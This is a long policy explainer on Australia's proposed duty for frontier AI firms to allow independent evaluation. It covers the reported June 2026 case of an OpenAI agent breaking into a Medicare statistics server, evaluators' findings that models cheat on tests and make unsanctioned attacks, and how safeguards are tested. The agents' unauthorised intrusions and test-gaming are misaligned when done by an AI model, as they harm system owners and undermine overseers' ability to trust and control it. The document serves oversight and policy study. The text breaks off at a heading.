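# Independent evaluation of frontier AI models under Australia's November 2026 reforms

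## What Australia announced, and what it left undecided

Independent evaluation of an AI model means that someone other than its developer tests the model or checks the developer's safety claims. The Australian government plans to require the companies behind the most advanced models to accept it. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced this requirement in Canberra on 10 November 2026 as one of six safety and security obligations for these companies, and promised a new regulator to enforce them. At the start of December, the obligation was still only government policy. No bill was before Parliament, and no company had to give anyone access to a model under it.

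The immediate trigger for the obligations was an incident in June 2026, when an AI agent belonging to OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, gained unauthorised access to a Medicare statistics portal. (An agent is a model that can act on a computer on its own, such as by running programs or opening websites.) The obligations are also part of a larger set of mandatory national rules for AI that Albanese had announced in July, two months before OpenAI told the government about the incident.

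### Frontier models and their evaluation

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of work, such as writing software and explaining a blood test. It gains its abilities from training on enormous amounts of data, and when training ends, not even the developer has a full list of them. An evaluation is an organised way of finding out what the model can do by trying it.

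A capability evaluation tests what a model can do. For example, testers might give it a simulated company network and record how far it breaks in. A safeguard evaluation tests how well the developer's protections (refusals, filters, monitoring) hold up against someone trying to misuse the model. Results depend heavily on elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing out the model's full ability with tools, prompts, computing power and repeated attempts. A model that fails a task in a quick trial may succeed after skilled testers have worked on it for a week.

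The timing of outside testing also matters. Before any customer sees a new model, its developer can use it in training, testing and daily work. This use is called internal deployment. Pre-deployment access lets an outside evaluator examine the model before it reaches customers or the public, while the developer can still hold it back or fix its safeguards. After release, anyone with an account can test the public version, but only with the safeguards on and under the company's terms of use, and by then any harm the model can do is already possible.

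### The six obligations

The obligations would fall on "frontier AI companies", which the government defines as developers of the most technologically advanced models, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026). An Associated Press story published by ABC News, *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026), quotes government documents that similarly refer to the most sophisticated models at the cutting edge of current capability. Neither definition includes a numerical threshold. The drafters could identify these companies by the computing power used in training, by test scores, or by letting a minister name them, and each method would cover a somewhat different set of firms. Because the definition is relative, a model at the frontier when the bill passes may be ordinary a year later, and its developer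 will want to know whether the duties lapse.

Reports of the announcement describe duties to:

- identify and manage serious risks;
- maintain security controls across all stages of a model's development and deployment;
- notify the government rapidly of incidents, including "misaligned behavior", which is conduct that conflicts with the developer's intentions;
- allow independent evaluation of models;
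- keep disclosing safety and security frameworks, the documents in which a developer sets out the dangers it watches for and how it will respond to them.

White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* also mentions additional cybersecurity safeguards, which may be a separate duty or another description of the security controls.

### What "allow" would commit a company to

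Albanese told reporters that the standards would require companies "to allow independent evaluation of their AI models", according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). The wording is the news agency's account of a press conference, and drafters will replace it with a clause that may run to pages. It is still a fair guide to the government's position, which commits it to little.

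Requiring companies to "allow" an evaluation is a weak obligation, because a company can comply simply by not obstructing it. If no evaluator with the money and skill comes forward, no test takes place and the company has broken no rule. The government could have required companies to commission evaluations, as listed firms must hire auditors. Or it could have required models to pass them, as a new medicine must satisfy a regulator before anyone may sell it.

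The word also covers very different degrees of access. At a minimum, a developer could comply by letting outsiders probe its public product without closing their accounts. Outsiders can already buy access to that product, so the developer's only real concession would be a promise not to punish people for testing it. At the other extreme, a developer would hand over an unreleased model with the safeguards removed, together with its internal test results and the time of engineers who can explain them.

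The meaning of "independent" is also unsettled. White describes the same duty as "third-party model evaluation", but a consultancy that a developer selects and pays is a third party and may not be independent. Independence depends on matters that the government has left open, such as who picks the evaluator, who can end its contract and who decides what happens to its report. A government institute would meet either description and, on the face of it, so would a foreign government's institute.

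The announcement also leaves unclear which models must be evaluated, and when. Read literally, "their AI models" covers every model that a frontier company makes, including small and old ones that nobody worries about and internal ones that warrant serious concern. The security duty, as Xinhua reports it, expressly covers "all stages of development and deployment", but the evaluation duty has no such phrase. That omission is weak evidence that the government means to confine evaluation to released models, because ministers choose words less carefully at a press conference than drafters do in a bill. If the government does want pre-deployment access, though, it has so far only implied it.

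By early December the government had not said whether it wanted evaluators to report only to the regulator, only to the developer, or to the public. Full publication would let customers and other researchers check the work, but a detailed account of how a model attacks a network, or of how testers got round its filters, would also help an attacker. The government had not named an evaluator either, or said at what stage models would be evaluated and how much access evaluators would have.

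### The proposed regulator

The regulator does not exist yet. The planned legislation would establish it, so its powers depend on what Parliament passes. Albanese has promised enforcement, and Xinhua reported that the regulator would be able to enforce "significant penalties" against companies that do not comply. ABC News reported that these penalties would be financial and that the government had yet to give details. The Rapid Review, a government review of the arrangements for AI cyber breaches, recommended that ministers consider criminal penalties for egregious non-compliance. Albanese accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, but this one commits the government only to considering criminal penalties.

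The size of the fines will matter, because a company that expects large revenues from launching on time can treat a small fine for refusing access as a cost of business.

A company would breach the duty to allow evaluation, and so face penalties, only by refusing or obstructing it. If a company opens its model to testers and they find that it gives a novice real help with a weapon, the company has still complied with that duty. Any penalty would have to come from another part of the package, most likely the duty to identify and manage serious risks. The test result would be good evidence of such a risk, and a company that released the model unchanged would have trouble showing that it had managed it. But nothing in the reports of the announcement links the two duties. If the drafters don't link them, the regulator could punish a company for refusing a test but have no way to act against one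 whose model did badly.

Australia has a precedent for a specialist body of this sort. It appointed an eSafety Commissioner in 2015, as ABC News notes, and since December 2025 the commissioner has enforced a ban on social media accounts for children under 16. The country has therefore shown that it will regulate large technology platforms through an office of its own. The comparison is limited because an official can check whether a twelve-year-old is able to open an account by trying to open one, but can examine an unreleased model only if the developer provides access.

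It is still undecided whether the new regulator would do any testing. The government already has a body for that kind of work, the Australian AI Safety Institute (Australian AISI). When ministers Ayres and Charlton announced it in November 2025, in *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute*, they said its purpose was "to evaluate emerging AI capabilities", to share information and to support timely action on risks. That makes it an obvious candidate, but the government has not named it as the evaluator under the new obligation.

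### The AI Standards and the timetable

The legislation that is to carry the obligations initially focused on other issues. On 15 July 2026, in a speech at the University of Sydney, Albanese announced a set of Australian Standards for AI that were to be "clear, consistent and mandatory" (University of Sydney, 2026). *AI in Australia's interests*, the accompanying release by Albanese, Ayres and Charlton, is mostly about data centres. Large data centres would be legally required to underwrite their own new power supply and pay their full share of connection costs. They would also have to cut their consumption when the grid needs it and use as little water as possible. The ministers also promised that no company should train AI on Australian creative works without the artist's control. The release mentions safety only briefly, in a plan to simplify the checking of "energy, water, safety and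 other requirements" and in a reference to the Australian AISI, and it does not mention evaluating models.

These origins matter for enforcement. A data centre needs Australian land and electricity, so the government can make access to them conditional. But a company can train a frontier model elsewhere and offer it to Australians over the internet. For the six obligations, the government has chosen to rely on companies' desire to do business in the country: the obligations would apply to all frontier companies that want to operate in Australia. "Operate" will need a definition. It might mean selling to Australian customers, keeping an office in Sydney, or running a data centre, and a company could do the first without the other two.

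In the July speech, *AI in Australia's interests*, Prime Minister Albanese said that no government could "press pause on all of this" and that none would want to. EconoTimes reports that the government describes the six duties as a way to build trust and attract investment. Those aims give the government reason to keep the evaluation duty light enough that companies still invest, but strict enough that the public trusts it.

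Reconciling these aims falls to the Office of AI, which Albanese set up inside the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet on the day of the speech. Two law firms' summaries, White & Case's *Australian AI Update* and Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026), say the office will coordinate the design of the standards. Baker McKenzie adds that it brings together AI work from across government. But Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot* says the office will draft the standards.

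Consultation has also moved from infrastructure towards models. The new AI laws were on the agenda on 26 August at National Cabinet, the forum of the Prime Minister and the state and territory leaders, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Meeting of National Cabinet* (2026). In September the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet published *Getting it right* (2026), a consultation paper on AI training and large data centres. By 6 October the consultation on mandatory standards also covered the safety of frontier models, according to International Business Times' *Australia Moves to Legislate Mandatory AI Infrastructure Standards* (2026).

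It is unclear when the standards will become law. In the July release, the ministers expected them to be "legislated early next year". Information Age, reporting the speech of the same day, wrote that the government expected to introduce the legislation to Parliament in early 2027. These dates could be months apart, because a bill has to pass both houses after it is introduced. On the day of the November announcement, EconoTimes reported that the government had set no date even for introduction. After the law passes, someone has to establish the regulator and hire people who understand frontier models, so the first compulsory evaluation is unlikely to come in early 2027, even if the bill is introduced then.

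The value of the obligation depends on questions the Office of AI still has to settle. One is who is qualified to evaluate a frontier model, which could be the regulator, the Australian AISI, private testers, or some combination of them. Another is whether Australia can insist on access before release when a company could launch later in Australia than elsewhere. Britain and the United States already have government bodies that test these models, and Australia might save a lot of money by using their results, if those bodies will share them and the results address Australian concerns. The drafters also have to decide how far to rely on tests, since a law that lets the regulator act on an evaluation assumes that the evaluation gives reliable information about the model.

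## The Medicare incident and the inquiries that followed

The Australian government proposed compulsory testing of AI models in 2024 and dropped the idea in 2025. It revived the idea in November 2026, after an unreleased OpenAI model broke into a government website.

### Policy before the incident

In September 2024 the Department of Industry, Science and Resources proposed ten mandatory "guardrails" for AI in high-risk settings, and suggested also applying them to general-purpose models. One would have required organisations to test their models and monitor them once in use. Another would have required a conformity assessment, a formal check that an organisation had met the other requirements. The department was willing to let developers do some of these checks themselves, so the proposal did not guarantee an outside examiner. The department also issued a voluntary standard with nearly the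 same content for companies to follow in the meantime.

That November, a Senate committee on the adoption of AI called for a dedicated law covering the whole economy. According to iTnews' *Gov should regulate 'high-risk' uses of AI, inquiry finds*, the committee's list of high-risk uses included general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT. Such a law would have covered a frontier model regardless of how its customers used it.

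The government's National AI Plan of December 2025 instead left out the guardrails and relied on existing laws and their regulators. The Australian Government (2026) tabled its reply to the Senate committee on 1 April 2026, about sixteen months after the committee's final report. It maintained that existing laws remained the foundation for handling the risks of AI.

There was a reasonable case for this. Most AI in Australia does ordinary work in fields that already have a regulator, and a bank that uses a model to assess loans still has to obey lending law. But these laws apply mainly when someone sells a product in Australia or the product harms someone there, so they give officials little reason to look at a model still in development. Eleven weeks after the government tabled its reply, a model that was still being developed got into a government website.

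### The breach and the delay in reporting it

The most detailed account of the breach is Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Minister for Government Services, Katy Gallagher, tabled in Parliament on 23 November. Sometime between about 4 and 5 am on 19 June in Canberra (still 18 June in the United States), an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. The company was running it internally, without the safeguards that its public models usually have. The agent first tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, the national health statistics agency, and failed. It then obtained both public and non-public data from the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website where Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, publishes figures on the public health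 insurance scheme.

The agent had no private account or password for the site. OpenAI later told Services Australia that the model had found a way to make the server run instructions sent through the public reporting page. The model read parts of the site's internal program files and settings, and obtained a list of files. It also created a small test file and read it back, so it could write to a government server as well as read from it. OpenAI told the agency that it had found no evidence that the model had reached patient records, personal information or credentials, deleted data, or kept access.

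Albanese later described the incident as minor for personal privacy but said it might have more serious implications in other areas. His remarks appear in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), a blog post that relays reporting by the Guardian and Reuters. The Guardian also reported that the agent had accessed three other systems in June.

OpenAI did not notice the incident at the time. Its security team had recorded it internally by 12 August, almost eight weeks later, after reviewing what the company called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The company told the Australian government another four weeks later, at 2.42 am on 10 September, by emailing an address that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public.

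The government caused some of the delay after that. Services Australia's staff first saw the email the following afternoon, in a daily check of the inbox, and confirmed on 15 September that the vulnerability was real. The Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the Australian AISI, which specialises in the behaviour of AI models, did not learn of the breach until nine days after OpenAI sent the email. In an apology published on 29 September, OpenAI conceded that it should have handled its response better.

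Australia had begun moving towards binding rules before the government knew of the breach. Albanese announced his standards in July, and Parliament set up a committee on AI in August. But the incident probably helps to explain why the rules came to include duties for frontier companies.

### The Rapid Review

The government's first formal response was a review of its own readiness. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) led the review and published its terms of reference on 24 September, two weeks after OpenAI's email. The *Terms of Reference* lists PM&C's partners as the National Cyber Security Coordinator, the Australian AISI, Services Australia and the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles electronic intelligence and cyber security. The government's November release also lists the Office of AI. These bodies had ready access to the facts, but they were partly judging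 their own conduct. Services Australia had overlooked the email for a day and a half, and the Office of AI was already working on the rules that the review was supposed to inform.

The terms of reference told the reviewers to look at:

- rules for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities;
- coordination and information-sharing inside government;
- what AI companies should have to tell the government, and how they should cooperate during an incident;
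- whether existing offences, penalties and enforcement deter such incidents;
- the defences of government networks.

The questions Albanese listed for his officials did not include outside testing of models, so the evaluation duty he announced in November went beyond them. He did, however, ask the officials in the terms of reference to inform the development of the AI Standards as a whole.

The reviewers judged the timing and method of OpenAI's first disclosure inadequate. They also found that the government's procedures, designed for malicious attacks, did not suit an incident in which a company's own agent misbehaved during a research task. Officials were unsure whether the incident was anything new, so they did not consider early on what it meant for policy.

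PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* says the government should work closely with AI developers and require prompt, detailed information from them, because they have "the greatest visibility of their models' capabilities, behaviours and emerging risks". It also accepts that the full extent of the risks is unknown, even to the developers. The June incident supports this second point. For almost eight weeks, OpenAI could not have reported the breach because it had not yet found it in its own records. A duty to share information does not help when the company lacks the information, which is one of the better arguments for letting outsiders look for themselves.

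Several of the 18 recommendations concern the government's access to developers. The first is to strengthen engagement with them through international forums, technical collaboration and staff exchanges, including secondments to frontier companies. A secondee would learn a lot about how a company tests its models. But secondments depend on the company's goodwill, and a company embarrassed by one secondee may refuse to accept another.

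The second recommendation is to keep encouraging frontier companies to set up research, training and safety work in Australia, "to maximise leverage" with them. A company with a training centre in Australia has something to lose there, and the government could make its permission conditional on access to models. But the government would be courting the companies it wants to constrain. If several countries are competing for the same investment, a company can choose the one that asks for the least.

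The next two deal with reporting. The reviewers asked the government to consider making companies report AI safety incidents, including misaligned behaviour, within a set time. They also asked it to explore legal protection for those who report incidents and near misses, modelled on Australia's "Limited Use" rules, which restrict what agencies may do with information that a company volunteers about a cyber attack. This protection would make companies more willing to report. It could also prevent the regulator from using what it learned as a ground for penalties, depending on how the law is drafted.

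Recommendation 8, potentially the most demanding for developers, is that the Attorney-General's Department consider a new "failure to prevent" offence and criminal penalties for serious breaches of regulation. The offence would apply where a company's model engages in harmful conduct and the company "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm". Bot Mutiny, citing the Guardian, reports that Australian AI researcher Toby Walsh wants criminal liability for those who run AI companies because he doubts any fine could be large enough to hurt such rich firms.

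Such an offence would affect independent evaluation even if the law never mentioned such evaluation. A company that had let outsiders test its model and fixed the problems they found could cite this as a reasonable step. But a company that did nothing about a bad report would be in a worse position than one that had never commissioned a report. Lawyers might therefore advise against voluntary testing, which is a reason to combine the offence with mandatory testing.

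The recommendations are not yet binding. They create no new duty and set no start date for reporting, as EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out.

On 10 November the government released only the recommendations. PM&C published the full review later, with a section on regulatory frameworks and international approaches under the heading of incentives for safe development. The main argument in the executive summary is that the market rewards companies for building more capable systems quickly, so regulation should create equally strong incentives for safety, with "meaningful consequences for harmful conduct" and international cooperation on standards and oversight. This case for penalties is a clear move away from the government's position in April, when it was still content with existing laws. The summary does not call for mandatory outside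 testing.

### The Joint Select Committee

Parliament's Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence was bolder about access. Labor MP Jo Briskey chaired it, with Liberal senator Jonno Duniam as co-chair. It was examining AI in general, including copyright, jobs and data centres, but news of the breach arrived while it was taking evidence.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before the committee in early October and repeated the company's apology. He said that OpenAI had added monitoring that lets staff stop training if a model uses the internet in a way it should not, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). He also said that OpenAI would support a mandatory framework for reporting similar incidents, which was a useful concession, though not an especially difficult one for a company already apologising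 for a late report. Such reporting would still depend on the company discovering the incidents, and outsiders would have to trust the new monitoring because OpenAI operates it.

On the night of 12 October the committee sent Albanese a letter of early advice. It recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. It also recommended that security agencies receive early access to new models, as a condition of letting companies train models in Australia.

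Embedded experts could follow a company's work from month to month and see models it never releases, whereas an evaluator usually examines a particular version of a model over a limited period. In June, however, an embedded expert would have had to notice something that OpenAI's own staff missed. Such experts would be of little use without access to the records of what the agents do, and the time and tools to search them. Their usefulness would also depend heavily on who paid them and who could dismiss them. The Rapid Review's secondments look similar, but secondees go to cooperate and learn, while the committee's experts would go to report.

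The proposal would make early access for the security agencies a condition of training models in Australia, so it would not apply to companies that train elsewhere. For companies that do train there, the condition could take effect before a model's release, and possibly during training, depending on what "early" means. The proposal would also favour security agencies over other evaluators. These agencies would want to know how a new model could attack networks or help defend them, and may be less interested in whether it misleads its users. They are also unlikely to publish much of what they find.

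Briskey told reporters that the committee reached consensus on the letter, although not all its members agreed with the overall approach. One of them, the independent senator David Pocock, complained that the Prime Minister's office had checked a copy before the committee sent it. The Queenslander's *‘Political’ concerns after AI inquiry’s letter vetted* (2026) reports that the Australian Associated Press saw the marked-up copy, on which a senior adviser had made suggestions and written "fine" beside some of the content. Briskey and Duniam insisted that the committee was working independently. If Pocock is right, the letter is weaker evidence of what Parliament wants and better evidence of what the government was prepared to hear a month before its own announcement.

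The final report came out by 24 November, two weeks after that announcement, with more than 40 recommendations. The committee wanted a new parliamentary committee to monitor AI, alongside the AI safety regulator that Albanese had already promised, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*. A standing committee could call the regulator's officials and ask what access they had sought and which companies had refused, though it could not test models itself. If evaluators do not publish their results, this questioning may be one of the few ways for the public to learn whether the duty is working.

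Telecompaper's *Australian AI committee backs data centre investment and local compute* reports that the committee also supported building capacity to train frontier models in Australia and recommended conditions on the companies that train them there. The October letter and the Rapid Review's second recommendation take the same approach of attracting the companies first, then using their presence to ask for more.

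Pocock rejected the bargain in a 69-page dissenting report. He accused the major parties of putting foreign AI companies' interests ahead of Australians' and of relying on "unrealistic promises of 'leverage'", according to CPA's *Pocock* (2026), an article in the newspaper of the Communist Party of Australia. He said the committee was too weak on some issues of fundamental concern to the community and completely silent on others. He called for a pause on all data centre approvals until strict rules are in place, and for a 5 per cent levy on data centre revenue.

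Pocock and the majority disagree partly about timing. The majority expects to gain influence over the companies as they invest. Pocock would settle the rules first, while the companies still need approvals that the government can refuse. His order seems safer for access to models, because a government will find it hard to threaten the owner of a data centre that already brings jobs and tax revenue. But a pause may send the companies to another country, leaving Australia with neither the investment nor the access. The measures CPA describes concern data centres and copyright, so they would not by themselves give evaluators access to a model.

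None of the committee's recommendations is law, and the government still has to respond to them. It can adopt some of them through the legislation planned for 2027, whose drafters will have to decide when in a model's life a duty to allow evaluation begins.

### Why a test at release would have come too late

Bot Mutiny, citing the Guardian, notes that Albanese gave no direct answer on 10 November when asked whether OpenAI would have broken the proposed laws in June, had they been in force. The answer probably depends on the duty. A duty to notify the government rapidly would have covered OpenAI's four weeks of silence between August and September, and a duty to maintain security controls at all stages of development might have covered the breach itself. A duty to allow independent evaluation would have made no difference if it applied only to models that a company was about to release.

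PM&C's terms of reference describe the model as "non-public". OpenAI had already given it a task on the open internet when it broke into the portal, so an evaluation a few weeks before launch would have come too late to prevent the breach. If OpenAI never launched that version, it would not have been evaluated at all. The evaluator might also have examined a safer product than the one that broke into the portal, because the June agent lacked the safeguards that OpenAI usually puts on its public models.

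To prevent the breach, someone would have had to test the agent before OpenAI connected it to the internet, and the company would have had to act on the result. At that stage a model may have no name or launch date, and people outside the company may not know it exists.

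## How outside evaluators test a frontier model

Evaluators use different tests to find out how good a model is at breaking into networks and whether it would do so unasked. Nobody had asked OpenAI's agent to break into a Medicare website, and testing its skill beforehand might not have shown whether it would. Evaluators also test the safeguards around a model, and auditors examine the company that built it. In a law, "independent evaluation" could refer to any of these.

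### Four kinds of evaluation

Success in a capability evaluation is strong evidence that a model can do a task, but failure is weaker evidence that it can't, because better elicitation might have changed the result. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the private testing company Irregular, reports that the OpenAI model averaged 100% on simulated network attacks and 52% on evasion, and that its offensive use could pose a meaningful risk to real systems. Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. In December the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's testing body, reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that the same model had broken into a hardened simulated network in every run it completed. Both results can be right, since the two evaluators may mean different things by "hardened", but anyone who had read only Irregular's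 report would have underestimated what the model could do.

OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra's safeguards with its own set of cyber jailbreaks, which are attempts to get round a model's rules. The model refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. An outside evaluator would repeat the test with requests the developer had not seen. The remaining 8.5% matters because attackers can try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, the chance of at least one success in twenty attempts would be 83%. This is only a rough guide, because real attempts are not independent and OpenAI also watches for risky accounts. A safeguard test can find weaknesses but can't show that it has found them all. Its results also go out of date quickly, because a developer can change its filters at any time.

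"Propensity evaluations" test a model's own conduct by giving it a task and an opportunity to misbehave. UK AISI found that every model it tested sometimes tried to cheat on its cybersecurity evaluations, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). It defined cheating as any prohibited or out-of-scope action that a model took to reach the task's goal. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of tests. In September, UK AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often in simulations than earlier OpenAI models had. Such attacks tamper with software that other people rely on.

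Of the four kinds of test, conduct tests are the most closely related to the June breach. But the rate of misbehaviour they measure depends on the situations the testers invent, and a model may behave differently if it recognises a test. A rate of 12.6% in a hacking exercise does not mean the model cheats on one in eight ordinary jobs.

An audit examines the company that develops a model. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that independent auditors use confidential information to verify developers' safety claims and compare their practices with relevant standards. They want audits to cover internal deployment, information security and how a company makes safety decisions, because a model can do harm even if it is never released to customers. Before June, for example, an auditor might have asked OpenAI how soon it reviewed the records of agents working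 on the open internet, which tests of the model would not have covered.

A company can have excellent procedures and still have a dangerous model, and an auditor who reads only documents won't discover an ability that nobody has measured. Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four levels by how much the auditor has to take on trust. At the lowest level, which they consider the best of current practice, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides. At the highest, the auditor could rule out serious deception by the company. They think the top two levels are not yet feasible.

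### Choosing a risk and building the tasks

Evaluators can't test for everything, so they begin by choosing a risk. UK AISI has studied more than 30 frontier systems since 2023, in fields that include cyber security, chemistry and biology. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises advice from the French evaluation institute INESIA that evaluators with little money should ask which decision their work will inform and what result would change it. A test can wait if the regulator would do the same thing whatever the score. This advice would suit a small institute in Canberra.

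The evaluator next writes a threat model, which describes who might cause the harm, what they already have, what steps they would need to take and which of those steps the model would make easier. If the concern is a criminal gang with no skilled hackers, the test should show whether the model can carry out a whole attack by itself. For a foreign intelligence service, which has plenty of hackers, it matters more whether the model makes experts faster. A threat model for the June breach would have no attacker, so the evaluator would want to know what an agent does when the obvious way to finish its job is blocked, as it was when the agent failed to get data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare.

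Evaluators then build tasks that stand in for those steps. UK AISI has a suite of 95 "capture-the-flag" exercises at four levels of difficulty, according to the technology news site The Decoder. In each one, the model must retrieve a hidden piece of text, which proves that it got in. The security firms Crystal Peak Security and Irregular helped build the advanced exercises. Short exercises are easy to repeat and show which skills a model has.

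The institute uses cyber ranges to test whether a model can combine those skills. These are simulated networks that the model has to work through from one machine to the next. UK AISI has acknowledged that its ranges lack features of well-defended real networks, such as staff who respond to an intrusion and penalties for setting off alarms.

Some harms are too dangerous to test directly. For example, evaluators will not have someone make a pathogen to see whether a model's instructions work. Instead, they ask the model expert questions or run a "human uplift study", which compares people who have the model's help with people who have, say, only an internet search. These studies take longer and need volunteers, but they come closer to measuring what matters in the threat model, which is how much more a person could do with the model than without it.

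### Levels of access

What the developer provides determines which of these tests an evaluator can run. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between access to the model, information about it, and the time allowed for testing.

The public interface gives evaluators the least access. They can test the safeguards as customers encounter them, but can't easily tell whether a model is unable to do a task or is refusing to. Request limits may also prevent them from running enough trials for a reliable result.

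Evaluators can avoid refusals by testing a version of the model without safeguards. UK AISI tests with the developers' cyber filters disabled to find a model's maximum capability, and describes this as common practice. The result approximates what someone could do after stealing the model or finding a way past its filters. But such a version is also hazardous when an evaluator runs it. In one cyber test where UK AISI had allowed internet access, the agents took unauthorised actions on GitHub, a real platform where programmers share code. The institute had to notify GitHub and has since changed its own security arrangements. An Australian evaluator that asked for this kind of access would need similar precautions.

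Many frontier models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Charnock and colleagues point out that this visible reasoning, or "chain of thought", can help an evaluator tell a real limit in the model's ability from a refusal or a low-effort attempt. It can also reveal a dangerous plan that the final answer leaves out. But the record is partial, because a model may not write down everything that affects its answer.

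Access to internal documents and staff lets an evaluator check the developer's claims. Useful material includes the company's test results, details of its safeguards and information about the training data. An evaluator who knows which tests the company ran can look for the ones it missed. An engineer can explain in ten minutes a strange result that an outsider might puzzle over for days. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) applies a distinction from conventional auditing: below some minimum of access, an auditor can give only "limited" assurance, not the stronger "reasonable" assurance, however careful the work. Companies have some reason to be cautious about giving access, since an evaluator who works for several of them may pass one company's secrets to another.

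The deepest access is to the weights, the numbers produced by training that make up the model. With them, an evaluator can examine the model's internal activity and train it further to see whether its refusals hide a dangerous ability. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, so developers guard them closely. Charnock and colleagues note that a developer can keep the weights on its own machines and let evaluators run some of these analyses through a controlled interface.

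Lack of time limits all of this testing. Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators usually get days rather than weeks. UK AISI and Apollo Research, a private evaluator, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from the American company Anthropic. In a week, a team can run tests it has already built, but it may not have time to fix one that breaks.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define it, so Charnock and colleagues propose a scale. They suggest that for a minor update, it might be enough for evaluators to question the model and see its answers, with minimal information. For a significant jump in ability, evaluators would get some view of the model's internals and substantial information. For a step change, they would get full access to the model and comprehensive information. Australia's drafters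 could use such a scale to define "allow", but someone would have to judge the size of the jump before the evaluation that would measure it.

### Elicitation, scoring and the Network's guidance

Australia has already helped to write guidance on the next steps. In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government testing bodies from nine countries and the European Union, published its first best-practice document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). Australia contributed through the Australian AISI, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026). The guidance covers automated evaluations, in which software, often another language model, marks the answers. It builds on a draft from the US Center for AI Standards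 and Innovation (CAISI), which NIST put out for public comment in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*.

The Network wants evaluators to define what they are measuring before they start. The definition should be specific, such as "ability to answer graduate-level science questions" rather than "danger in biology", which people could dispute afterwards. Evaluators should then check that an existing test measures that ability. The test should not be so easy that all the leading models score near the top, or so widely published that the models may have trained on the answers. The Network also considers it best practice to settle the method, and even draft the report, before the team gets the model.

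Elicitation comes next. The danger is that testers tune their prompts and settings to the particular questions and then report a score that the model could not reach on others. So the guidance divides the questions into separate sets:

- two to five for a first look;
- typically 70 to 80% for tuning;
- the remaining 20 to 30% for the final score, which no one should look at until tuning is over.

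The Network calls neglecting this separation "one of the most common and consequential mistakes" in elicitation. It offers the percentages as a rule of thumb, and a tester with thousands of questions could hold back a larger share.

The scoring method can greatly change the result. A model that succeeds at a task one time in ten has an average score of 10%, but its expected score is about 65% if the tester allows ten attempts and counts the task as solved when any of them works. The average suits a business that wants reliable work, while the higher figure is relevant to an attacker who can keep trying. The guidance leaves the choice to evaluators but asks them to say which method they used, run several trials of each question and report the uncertainty. Where a model marks the answers, people should check a sample of its marks.

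Evaluators should also keep full records of each run and read some of them, particularly the failures. A low score may come from a misread instruction or a fault in the computer service that runs the model, and a high score may come from cheating, such as finding the answers online. Evaluators should report any sign that the model recognised the test, though a model may recognise a test without showing it.

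The guidance is a sound basis for a first screening, which is probably where a new Australian team would start. It does not cover agents, safeguards, conduct, human uplift, or how to build new tests or interpret results, so an evaluator could follow all of it and never run a test relevant to the Medicare breach. UK AISI says the Network will pay particular attention to agents in its further work.

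### Thresholds, human baselines and reports

Interpreting a test score requires a threshold, and developers set these thresholds in their safety frameworks. OpenAI rates a model's cyber capability as "Critical" if, without human help, the model can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems, or devise and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal. "Many", "novel" and "hardened" all require judgement, and OpenAI itself decides whether its model has crossed the threshold it wrote. An outside test gives others a way to check that decision. Before it released GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said only that it could not rule out the Critical level. Asking whether a level can be ruled out is a more cautious standard than waiting for proof that a model has reached it, and a law could adopt that standard.

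Evaluators can also compare a model with people. UK AISI uses "time horizons", which measure the tasks a model can complete by how long they take human experts. In February 2026 it estimated that the time horizon for cyber tasks, at 80% reliability, had been doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. In November 2025 it had estimated a doubling time of eight months, and newer models have since exceeded the February projection too. At the February rate, the time horizon grows nearly sixfold in a year, so a reassuring result is soon out of date.

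The evaluator then reports to the developer, which can fix problems and correct factual mistakes. Brundage and colleagues want companies to have that chance without unduly influencing the conclusions. They say developers can now substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that rely on confidential information.

Canada's AI Safety Institute recommends that evaluators publish the purpose of a test, the method, the exact configuration of the model and the uncertainty. Its paper *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by the Canadian industry department, ISED, also recommends withholding details that would help someone misuse a model or spoil the test for later use. The configuration is easy to overlook, but a score for an unreleased version without safeguards is weak evidence of what a customer can do with the product on sale.

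### The Zero Energy test

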